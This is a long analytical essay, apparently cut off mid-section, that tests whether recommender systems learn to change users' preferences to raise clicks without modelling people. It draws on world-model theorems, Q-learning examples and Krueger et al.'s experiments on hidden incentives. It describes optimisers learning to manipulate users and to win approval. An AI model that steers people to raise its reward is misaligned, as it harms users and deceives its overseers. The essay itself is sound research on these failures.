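# Whether a simple optimising system needs to model people to cause large harms

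## The claim and what it would take to prove it

A recommender system, or recommender, is a program that selects and orders the items a person sees next, such as the posts in a social media feed, the video that plays after the current one, or the products on a shop's front page. Companies commonly tune recommenders to raise engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that these programs have changed their users' politics on a scale that endangers democracies. He later added that the programs do not know people exist.

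Russell argues that a simple optimiser can do people great damage without understanding them. A simple optimiser is a system that adjusts its choices to raise one measured quantity, without general knowledge or reasoning. He has repeated the argument in lectures, interviews and testimony to the US Senate, usually in a few sentences. It contains several claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

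### Russell's argument

The passage in the book, which Murray, in *Algorithms That Change Us*, quotes at length, comes down to four steps.

1. A content-selection algorithm typically aims to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents.
2. Predictable users yield more clicks, because the algorithm can feed them items they are likely to click on.
3. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.
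4. So the way to maximise click-through is to change users' preferences, and the algorithm learns to do this as it would learn to change any other part of its environment.

Russell says the consequences include a revival of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract in democracies and, possibly, the collapse of NATO and the European Union. He attributes them to "a few lines of code", though he grants that some humans helped.

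Russell offers little support for the third step in the passage, saying only that it is hard to imagine which articles would reliably attract a die-hard centrist. The second step is also weaker than it looks, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. Predictability can be valuable in a different business. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes a platform that sells forecasts of what its users will do, then pushes them to behave as forecast. For a system that counts clicks, the argument needs people who click more, and Russell's later wording is closer to this. In *Rise of the machines* (2022), an episode of the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, he said that the way to maximise clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", somebody more susceptible to whatever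 comes next.

The remark about ignorance comes from Russell's Reith Lectures, which the BBC broadcast in 2021. Computing's *Social media* quotes him as saying that the algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds". On the podcast he explained that the algorithm represents a person as a click history, say the last hundred or thousand items and whether the person clicked on each. It learns a policy, a rule that uses this history to pick the next item, with the aim of getting the highest rate of clicking in the long term. Russell thinks that future systems with some knowledge of human psychology could be much more effective at this, so better AI would bring worse results.

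Russell's certainty varies with the occasion. On the podcast he called the available data suggestive but not conclusive, because the platforms keep the records that would settle the matter, and he based the claim that algorithms have learned to manipulate people on "the mathematical models that we built". In his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, and for the manipulation itself he cited a *Wired* article he had co-written. In *AI Regulation*, his opening statement at a 2023 Senate hearing, he told senators without qualification that social media algorithms had learned to maximise clicks by manipulating users and polarising societies.

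### How a recommender learns

A recommender works in a loop. It scores each available item for the user at that moment, shows the items with the highest scores, records what the user does, and uses the record to adjust later scores. Designs differ in what the score stands for, and Russell's argument depends on that difference.

The simplest recommender design predicts clicks. Engineers train a program on millions of past cases, each labelled with whether the user clicked, and the program learns to estimate the chance of a click in a new case. The recommender then shows the items with the highest estimates. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls learning from labelled examples the most common method in the field.

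A bandit algorithm (named after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine) learns by trying different items and keeping a running estimate of how much reward each brings. It mostly picks the best item so far, but occasionally tries others in case its estimates are wrong. A basic bandit treats each choice as separate and does not account for how today's item affects the user tomorrow.

Reinforcement learning does take that into account. The system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, including reward that arrives many steps later because an early action changed the situation. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the system seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

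r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0 only the next click matters, and the optimisation is myopic. With γ near 1 it is long-horizon: the system optimises the total result of many successive actions. Some reinforcement learners contain a world model, a predictor of how the environment will change after each possible action. Others are model-free. They learn directly how much reward tends to follow each action in each situation, and they never build the predictor.

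Russell's fourth step requires something to optimise for long-term results, but this need not be the algorithm itself. A recommender that ranks items purely by the chance of an immediate click does not score higher for making a user click more next month. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that companies repeatedly retrain and retune their recommenders, and that this outer loop can itself push towards long-term strategies. If a company tests several versions of a click predictor and keeps whichever brings the most use over a quarter, it is selecting for effects over three months, even though each version ranks items only by the chance of an immediate click.

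### Four claims

Russell's conclusion holds only if all of the following are true.

1. The system changes people.
2. It does so because the change raises its score.
3. The resulting harm is large.
4. The system needed no model of people to do it.

To show that a recommender changes people, a researcher has to say what they would have been like otherwise. As Carroll and colleagues point out, "otherwise" could mean a feed in random order, a feed in order of time, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and the answer may differ for each. People also change without any influence from software. What kind of change counts is also disputed. A video site that introduces someone to an unfamiliar channel has given them information, and they may watch more as a result without any change in what they want. Russell claims that the wants themselves change. Critics of recommenders have not always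 distinguished between these effects. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for those ideas as mixed, in a literature where nearly every paper seems to use its own definitions.

Better data would not settle what counts as harm, because somebody has to judge which changes in people's preferences are bad. Russell himself observes, in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), that reading the *Financial Times* also changes a person's preferences, and that users whom a feed has drawn into extremism do not resent it, since they now think their new views are correct. Somebody also has to divide responsibility between the algorithms and the people who respond to them. Russell says that a human industry of clickbait and disinformation grew up around the algorithms and exploited them. *Understanding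 Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes US politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. In that case the ranking may damage public life by changing what politicians write, even if no reader's preferences change.

The remaining two claims, about why the system changes people and what information it needed, make Russell's argument distinctive. They are also the easiest to assume without proof.

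### Serving tastes and changing them

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a recommender will make ten recommendations to one user. Ordinary items get a click 30 per cent of the time. A partisan item gets a click only 25 per cent of the time, but a user who has seen it clicks on 40 per cent of everything that follows. A myopic system always shows ordinary items and averages 3 clicks. A long-horizon system shows the partisan item first because the resulting change in the user raises the average to 0.25 + 9 × 0.40 = 3.85 clicks.

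If the partisan item instead gets a click 35 per cent of the time, the myopic system shows it too, because it is the best item available, and the user changes just as before. Here the change is a by-product of serving current tastes. An observer who sees only the feed and the user's drift into partisanship cannot tell which process produced them. The sign of a learned strategy is that the system gives up clicks now to make the user click more later.

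In *Performative Prediction*, a review of predictions that influence what they predict, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) similarly separate learning, in which a system fits existing patterns, from steering, in which it changes them. The field's mathematics is much more developed than its data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still reports a clear shortage of realistic datasets.

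The best-known doubt about Russell's version is Freitas-Groff's *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2021. Freitas-Groff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users, but asked whether any present system does. It seemed hard to him to make people more predictable, and he expected any gain from doing so to be lost in random noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. In the comments, where he appears as zdgroff, he added that lastingly changing someone's preferences probably takes prolonged exposure. The recommender would have to suggest many videos to bring about the change, and the direct reward from clicks on those videos would far exceed any later reward from the person's changed preferences.

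Noise is the weaker half of this objection, because a large platform has far more data than an experimenter. Distinguishing a click rate of 30.0 per cent from one of 30.1 per cent, with a gap of two standard errors, takes about 1.7 million recommendations on each side if clicks are independent, and Russell puts social media traffic at trillions of events a week. The problem of credit is harder to solve with scale. When a user clicks more in June, the system has to trace the increase to particular items from March, among thousands of others. Short-horizon methods do not attempt this.

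The point about existing tastes is harder to answer. A system can gain clicks both by serving people's tastes and by changing them, but where the item that changes people is also the one they most want to click on, their existing tastes are enough to explain why the system shows it. A commenter in the same thread, reallyeli, argued that people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they become more extreme. He proposed two tests. One is to offer the algorithm a choice between an item with a high chance of a click and an item with a lower chance that polarises those who do click, which is the first version of the made-up case above. The other is to ask whether training would still produce a system that promotes extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. He guessed that it would.

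That counterfactual gives "because" a usable meaning without referring to what an algorithm wants. Carroll and colleagues offer a more formal definition, in which a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward, or reduces the error, that the system receives in training. They make this precise with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from the system's actions, through features of the world, to its reward. If a path from action to reward passes through the user's preferences, the system has an incentive to influence those preferences. A recommender that optimises the sum of its rewards over time has such a path, because the post it shows today affects the user's preferences tomorrow, which in turn affect what the user clicks.

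An incentive in this sense is easy to establish but does not prove much, because the system may never act on it. It may have too little data, training or capacity, or training may have settled on some other adequate policy. Carroll and colleagues use the word "intent" for systems that reliably act on their incentives, and they state explicitly that the term does not ascribe a mind. A system has intent to perform a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed how to measure this. One definition they review counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and its own world model predicted no better result from any of them, judged by its own objective. Another depends on whether the system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different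 way. An experimenter can test this without access to the system's internals by breaking the link between content and later preferences in a simulation, training the system again, and checking whether the behaviour goes away.

### Three meanings of "modelling people"

Whether the system needed a model of people depends on what "a model of people" means, and writers on the subject use the phrase in at least three ways.

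An explicit model of people is a component that engineers built to represent what people want, believe or will do. A program that simulates how a voter's opinions respond to news would be one. Strictly, a click predictor is one too, since engineers built it to represent what a person will do next, but it is very narrow because it covers only behaviour and leaves out wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that platforms routinely and mistakenly treat users' behaviour as a guide to what they want.

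An implicit model is information about people that training has stored in a system's parameters without anyone designing it in. Some orchids have flowers that resemble a female bee closely enough to attract males, which then carry the pollen. An orchid has no brain, but natural selection has put information about bees into its flower, and anyone who studied the flower could learn a good deal about what bees look like and what male bees respond to. A policy trained on billions of clicks may likewise carry information about its users, such as which histories belong to people whose interests are about to shift.

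The third possibility is that the system has no model of people at all. The nearest example is a system that only keeps a tally of how well each of its settings has scored. It doesn't distinguish one person from another or predict how anyone will change. If this tally counted as a model because an average click rate is a fact about people, every system that learns from human behaviour would have a model, and whether a system needs one to cause large harms would no longer be an interesting question.

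In his podcast interview, Russell describes a system that uses a thousand past clicks to choose the next item. If model-free reinforcement learning produced that system, the claim that it needed no model of people is true in the explicit sense, because nobody built a predictor of users and the system never uses one. The claim may well be false in the implicit sense, since Carroll and colleagues note that the world models of model-free learners are often implicit and hard to access. If the platform instead ranks items with an ordinary click predictor, the claim is false even in the explicit sense, although Russell would still be right that nothing in the machine represents a mind, a party or a country.

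Russell's claim that a recommender learns to change people as a strategy, yet is ignorant of them, contains some tension. Stronger evidence of a strategy, such as the recommender sacrificing clicks at the right moment with the right users, apparently also implies that it contains more information about people. If the changes were only a clumsy by-product, they would be easy to reconcile with ignorance. The two parts of the claim fit together best if "ignorance" means only that the system has no concept of a human being, which leaves open what its parameters encode about how people click.

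## Theory: when a successful optimiser must contain a model

Russell claims that a system can learn a strategy for changing people while remaining ignorant of them. Whether this is possible is partly a mathematical question, because several theorems give conditions under which a system that succeeds at a task must contain a model of what it acts on. Before turning to the theorems, this section describes two cases where optimisation works although nothing in the process understands anything.

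### Parasites and the Outcome Pump

Hairworms grow inside crickets and grasshoppers on land, but the adults mate in water. A cricket with a mature worm inside it will jump into a pond or stream, where the worm wriggles out and the cricket often drowns. The worm has no concept of a cricket. Over many generations, natural selection favoured worms whose chemistry happened to push their hosts towards water, because those worms left more offspring.

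Selection for a single quantity, the number of surviving offspring, can produce a reliable way of changing another animal's behaviour that harms that animal. This can happen even when the reward comes late, because selection acts on the total at the end of the life cycle, whatever caused it. A company that retunes its recommender by quarterly results can likewise reinforce late gains without tracing their cause.

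The analogy is weaker in other respects. A hairworm cannot benefit from what crickets already like doing, whereas a recommender can get most of its clicks by serving existing tastes. Cricket nervous systems have also stayed much the same for a very long time, while a platform's users and content change within months, which leaves time for far fewer rounds of selection. The worm also carries an implicit model of its host, because its chemistry, like the orchid's flower, fits the animal it works on.

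Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a purer case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). His Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the pump is connected to a coin and set to heads, the coin comes up heads. In the story, someone in a wheelchair uses the pump to get their aged mother out of a burning building, and sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body away from the building.

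The pump has no model of the mother or of what her child wants. It doesn't favour cruel outcomes either, because it leaves the relative odds of the futures that meet its condition unchanged. Suppose that, without the pump, a firefighter would carry the mother out one time in 100 and an explosion would throw her out one time in 10,000. If the pump requires only that she be outside, the firefighter will carry her out about 99 per cent of the time. If it requires her to be 100 metres away within ten seconds, only the explosion meets the condition. The harm comes from strong selection for a condition that leaves out most of what matters, and it doesn't depend on any knowledge of people.

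A recommender cannot work like this. The pump needs no model because it can use the world itself, rerunning it as often as necessary without penalty. A recommender sees each day only once, and it can use Monday's clicks on Tuesday only if it stores information about them. The theorems concern what information it has to store.

### Every good regulator

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity within bounds, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If the claim held and a recommender were a good regulator of its users' clicking, it would have to be a model of its users.

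Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish the claim in their title. By a model they meant, roughly, something that behaves like a coarse-grained copy of the system it controls. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex" in Conant and Ashby's terms. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, read the proof as showing that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, its unpredictability) must respond to each state with one fixed action. On their reading, Conant and Ashby then interpreted this table of states and actions as a model. But the table may list the same action for every state, in which case the regulator hardly models anything.

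Another obstacle to applying the theorem to a feed is that maximising clicks is not regulation. Suppose users click on 2 per cent of the items in an unsorted feed, and a recommender raises this to 30 per cent. If clicks are independent, the entropy of the click record rises from about 0.14 to 0.88 bits per item, because a record consisting almost entirely of misses is easy to predict. The recommender has therefore done badly by a standard that rewards low entropy.

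Control theory has a related, rigorous result called the internal model principle. As Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a controller that perfectly and robustly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. The classical result holds for linear systems, but no equally general version exists for nonlinear ones, and people probably do not respond linearly to what they read. Ruffini instead defines a model by shared information. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest program that describes the world. He proves that the more a regulator simplifies the world's output, compared with having no regulator, the less likely it is that the regulator and the world share little information. This result also applies to systems that make an output simpler, so it does not cover the recommender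 in the example above, which makes the output more complex.

Virgo and colleagues keep the word "every" but redefine a "model" as a set of beliefs that an outside observer attributes to the regulator. For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. It turns the heating on when the temperature falls below 20 and off when it rises above 24, and the temperature never overshoots by more than a degree. An observer can treat the "on" state as the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and the "off" state as the belief that it is between 20 and 25. The attributed belief changes whenever the heating switches on or off, and it is always true. Neither belief includes a temperature outside the permitted range, so the observer can describe the thermostat as always believing that it is succeeding.

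The general method uses pairs of states, one of the regulator and one of its environment. The observer looks for a set of acceptable pairs that the combined system never leaves once it has entered. For each state of the regulator, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that any such set yields beliefs that update consistently with what the regulator senses and that always imply success. Conversely, beliefs of that kind about the environment yield such a set. Under their definition of regulation, every good regulator therefore has a model.

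However, the model may be trivial, as they admit. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door. It has only one internal state, so it can be attributed only one, unchanging belief, that the door is in an acceptable position. They put a detective at the other extreme, since the beliefs attributed to a detective change with every clue. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. So is a program that shows everyone the same list of posts, if the list happens to keep the click rate above some minimum. The program has a model of its audience in this sense, but nobody could learn anything about the audience by examining the program.

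### Recovering a world model from choices

To prove a stronger result, we need a stricter definition of "world model". Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply the term to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy can be viewed as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a world model more specifically, as an approximation, with limited error, of the environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability P is the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

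Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent sees the current state in full. A goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained so that the agent must complete them in order, and the number of goals in a chain is its depth, n. An "or" between two chains lets the agent choose which to pursue.

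A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Richens and colleagues call it bounded, with failure rate d, if its chance of success on every goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − d) times the best any policy could achieve. If d = 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as an ideal agent would. The definition does not depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

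The proof recovers the transition probabilities from what the agent does first when given choices. Suppose the state is a simulated user who watches only sport, the action is to show a political video, and P is the chance that the user then switches to politics. An experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press button A, then show the video ten times, with the user back in the sport-only state each time, and get at most k switches. Alternatively, it can press button B, do the same, and get more than k switches. The experimenter can tell from the button which alternative the agent is pursuing.

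If P is 0.3 and k is 2, an ideal agent presses B, because more than two switches occur about 62 per cent of the time. If k is 3, it presses A, because three or fewer occur about 65 per cent of the time. The experimenter raises k from zero, sees the agent change buttons at 3, and can conclude that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. More attempts narrow the interval. An imperfect agent may change buttons a little early or late, but the limit on its failure rate also limits the size of this error.

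Each attempt adds two links to the chain (get to the state and take the action, then obtain the result) and the button adds one, so N attempts require a depth of 2N + 1. If P̂ is the experimenter's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

The following values come from putting numbers into the formula.

| P | Depth n | Failure rate d | Largest possible error |
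|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

An error bound of 0.71 is no constraint, since an estimate between 0 and 1 cannot miss a true value of 0.5 by more than 0.5. At depth 51, which allows 25 attempts, an ideal agent's choices reveal the probability to within 0.10. The choices of an agent that succeeds only half as often reveal it almost as precisely, while those of an agent that succeeds 1 per cent as often may reveal nothing about it. But greater depth can make up for a high failure rate, so an agent that handles very long chains must encode accurate probabilities even if it usually fails.

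The last row matters most for recommenders. When P is 0.01, the possible error is twice the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not have learned the rare transitions. If a single video seldom changes anyone's politics, a competent agent may not have learned how often it does.

They also tested the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and queried them with goals of increasing depth. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.031 at a depth of 600. The error fell even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents were model-based, meaning that each explicitly learned a world model and used it to plan.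 The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that a model forms in a system built without one.

Richens and colleagues conclude from the theorem that there is no model-free path to general agents. By "contain", they mean that the information is in the policy. They do not claim that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. The theorem therefore guarantees what the previous section called an implicit model.

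### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula divides by zero at a depth of 1, which could mean either that short-sighted agents need no world model or only that the proof fails for them. Richens and colleagues settle this with a second theorem about myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. They prove that even an optimal myopic agent need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability.

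To act optimally, a myopic agent only has to pick the best action for each possible target. If all actions in an environment have identical effects, every action is equally good, so any pattern of choices is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the choices cannot rule this environment out, and so cannot put limits on any single probability.

An ordinary click-ranking recommender is myopic in much this way. If it shows a football clip above a cooking clip, an observer who assumes it is optimal can infer that the football clip is at least as likely to get a click. The observer can't infer the actual chances, which could be 30 and 20 per cent, 3 and 2 per cent, or equal. The ranking is still information about a person. If engineers built the recommender to estimate click probabilities, it contains those estimates whether or not an observer can infer them from its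 choices. The theorem shows that such a system can do its job perfectly without a model of how its users will change, but any actual system may still contain one.

### Randomness and hidden states

The assumptions that the policy is not random and that the environment is fully visible both fail for real platforms. A bandit algorithm randomises on purpose, and nobody can observe a user's preferences directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

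The choices of an agent that acts partly at random still reveal the transition probabilities, provided its failure rate is below one half. The error bound is larger, though it still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. The limit is one half because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons picks the better alternative half the time. It therefore achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices carry no information. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at fewer goals than Richens and colleagues required, since goals that offer a choice between two chains are enough.

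The result for hidden states is odder because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems to mean that an agent can know about a world it cannot observe. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof demand very little skill. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right state as often as necessary, so its only real decision is the first one, about which alternative is more likely. It needs the probability to make that decision, even if it never finds out whether it succeeded. He adds that the result might be false if the agent were penalised for taking a long time.

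He also notes that an optimal agent may not need the true probabilities if its goals refer only to what it observes, rather than to the true states of the world as in the proof. In the extreme case where every state produces the same observation, the best policy does not depend on those probabilities.

A recommender fits that exception fairly well. Its score is a count of clicks, which are observations. The score doesn't include the user's interests and political views, which are hidden states. A recommender could therefore be very good at getting clicks without encoding how a user's views change, as long as it encoded how clicks follow from earlier clicks and items. Cifuentes leaves the question of how much such an agent must encode to future work.

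### A system with one fixed goal

An even larger difference between the theorems and recommenders is that the agent in the proof accepts any of a large family of goals. The experimenter learns about the world by changing the goal and observing how the agent's behaviour changes. A recommender has one goal, which its engineers chose before training, and nobody can give it another, such as producing at most three political conversions out of ten.

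The made-up recommender from the previous section shows how little an observer can learn from a system's choice under one goal. With ten recommendations to make, the long-horizon system opened with the partisan item, accepting a 25 per cent chance of a click instead of 30 because the user would then click on 40 per cent of later recommendations. Suppose an observer sees this choice, trusts that it is optimal, and knows every figure except the 40 per cent. Ordinary items alone would bring 3 clicks on average, so 0.25 plus nine times the unknown rate must be at least 3. The observer can conclude only that the rate is at least 30.6 per cent, which means it could be 31 per cent or 90.

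If the system also shows the partisan item when only two recommendations are left, the unknown rate must be at least 35 per cent. Each new situation in which the system has to choose well adds a constraint on that rate. This is a small example of how the Richens theorem works, and it shows that a policy has to contain information more because the tasks vary than because it succeeds at any one of them.

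Harm is not connected to variety in this way. In this example every user responds in the same way, so a program could find the harmful policy by trying two settings, "partisan first" and "ordinary only", and keeping whichever brought more clicks. It would store two averages and treat all users alike, yet on a large platform it would push millions of people towards partisanship.

The conclusion changes if people respond differently. Suppose the partisan item raises later clicking to 40 per cent in half of the users and lowers it to 10 per cent in the other half. Showing it to everyone first now brings an average of 2.5 clicks, against 3 for ordinary items, so the program with two settings will leave it out. A system that can tell the halves apart will show it only to the susceptible half and average about 3.4 clicks. Here the harmful strategy increases clicks only for a system with information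 about individual people. Whether changing users requires a model of them therefore depends on how much their responses vary, which none of the theorems covers.

They also measure success against the best possible policy, but a system can cause large harms while performing far worse than that. A system that gained only a hundredth of the clicks available from changing its users could still affect many of them. At that level of performance, the guarantee implies nothing about whether the system contains a model, unless the goals are extremely deep.

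So the theorems do not show that a harmful recommender must model people, or that it cannot. They do give reason to doubt an inference that Russell's wording invites, that a system contains no information about people if nobody designed it to model them. A system that could steer many kinds of user towards many different ends would have to encode a good deal about how people change, even if its engineers gave it no model of them, whereas a system that steers everyone in one direction would not. Simulated learners have changed their users without any explicit user model, but that alone does not show which kind of system they are.

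### Building AI that does not model people

Some researchers have proposed keeping models of people out of advanced AI for the sake of safety. Much safety research tries to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities comparable to a human's, learn what people value from their statements, behaviour or approval. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, gave reasons for caution about this and urged researchers to put more effort into designs that work well without human models. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) summarised the post as a call to begin prioritising such designs, but Kumar and Garrabrant asked for them alongside the existing approaches and acknowledged that avoiding human models seems difficult.

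One of their reasons is that a model of people can make a system's work harder to check. If an AI designs a city's transport network without any model of people, and people judge the design to be good, their judgement is independent evidence about the design. But if the AI has a model of what people approve of, the design may be good at winning approval instead. This worry concerns manipulation by a capable system, and it assumes that information about people is what makes manipulation possible.

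How much the proposal would protect against Russell's kind of harm depends on what counts as a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant define the term broadly, to include models grounded in observed behaviour and models of human behaviour that nobody intends as a record of preferences. A click predictor fits this definition, so the proposal, read literally, would prevent the harm by ruling out almost every commercial recommender. The platform would have to order its items some other way, such as by time, and would presumably serve its users' tastes less well.

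A narrower reading would forbid only components that represent individual users or their minds. This would help in the example where half of the users are susceptible, because the system could no longer pick them out, but it would not help where everyone responds alike. The program with two settings has no such component to remove, and it does harm because its score depends on how people behave after it has acted on them. Removing that dependence is a different precaution from removing knowledge of people. An AI that designs bridges and is scored on load tests can't raise its score by changing anyone's mind, even if it was trained on many psychology books. A chronological feed stores nothing about its readers, but if the company adjusts the feed's length, notifications and autoplay every quarter and keeps whatever raises use, the company is still selecting for effects on people.

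## Simulations: recommenders that learn to change their users

Suppose a user clicks on 30 per cent of the ordinary items a recommender shows. The recommender also has some unattractive items, which the user clicks on only 10 per cent of the time, but once the user has seen three of them, the click rate on everything shown afterwards rises to 60 per cent. Over ten recommendations, showing only ordinary items brings 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 expected clicks, while showing three unattractive items first brings 3 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.60 = 4.5. The second policy loses 0.6 expected clicks over the first three recommendations and gains 0.3 on each one after that, so the two policies are level at five recommendations, and changing the user gets more clicks over any longer run.

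A program can learn this using only a table. Each row stands for one combination of how many unattractive items the user has seen and how many recommendations remain. Its two entries estimate the clicks still to come if the program next shows an ordinary item or an unattractive one. After each recommendation, the program moves the entry for its choice slightly towards the sum of the result (1 for a click, 0 for none) and the higher entry in the row it has now reached. This is Q-learning, a standard method of model-free reinforcement learning. Like a bandit algorithm, the program also occasionally chooses at random. If it shows an unattractive item at random in one in 20 recommendations, about one user in 87 will see three or more.

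That is enough, given many users. For people who have seen three unattractive items, the table's entries settle at 0.6 clicks per remaining recommendation, or 4.2 when seven remain. The entries for earlier steps then rise to reflect this gain. With eight recommendations left and two unattractive items already shown, showing a third is worth 0.1 + 4.2 = 4.3 clicks. Showing the second is worth 4.4, and showing the first is worth 4.5. Opening with an ordinary item is worth at most 4.2, because it delays the change by a step, so the program opens with the unattractive items. If its discount factor is 0, the entries hold only the chance of the next click, which is 0.3 for an ordinary item and 0.1 for an unattractive one, and the program shows unattractive items only by accident.

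A reader could work out from the table that people click 60 per cent of the time after three unattractive items, so it contains an implicit model of users, though a very simple one that does not represent what they want.

### Myopic learners and the loop around them

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by predicting better, but it can also improve if its users become easier to predict, either because their interests change or because the unpredictable ones leave. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when a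 learner begins to exploit a shift that its designers did not intend it to use.

They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would raise the score but the learner would not pick it up, however much capacity and training it had, and revealed if the learner would pick it up more often than chance. To find out what reveals an incentive, they built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should easily act on any incentive revealed to it.

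In the first test, a program guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its score falls as the squared error of its guesses rises. The intended solution is to guess zero for both. But if its guess for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Such a guess adds about 0.25 to the expected error now but reduces it later.

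The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a properly myopic learner should defect. Cooperating corresponds to showing the unattractive items in the example above, since it gives up reward now to improve the situation later.

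Plain learners almost always passed both tests. They adjust after each step using only that step's result, which carries no information about its effect on the next step. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at intervals, overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often failed, even though each learner was as myopic as before and the measure of success had not changed. Larger populations are more likely to include a learner that happens to make the long-term investment, and shorter intervals give the loop more chances to copy it.

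A loop that compares learners after several steps can reward earlier sacrifices. But learners also failed when the loop ran after every step, and Krueger and colleagues traced this to a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it is benefiting from that earlier move when the loop compares scores. In their example, one of five cooperators switches to defecting. It gains half a point, and the loop copies it over a neighbour. At the next step, the original defector suffers from its own defection and has the lowest score, so the loop overwrites it with the copy, while the other three go on cooperating.

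The same correlation can mislead a single learner that has no outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, Q-learning averages the reward that follows each move. If each move were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a program that mostly repeats itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, so the two averages can become equal. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues display, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Their appendix reports that the failure occurred in 10 of 30 runs, and only after they had planted a memory of defection in the program and fixed a favourable starting state. Without this preparation, the program always learned to defect. The outer-loop failures occurred without such preparation, and they are closer to what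 happens when a company keeps whichever version of its recommender did best last quarter.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that received a user's type and predicted which article the user would choose. Whenever it put an article at the top, that type of user became slightly more interested in similar articles. Users also came back more often if the top article interested them. An outer loop compared the accuracy of 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied the best.

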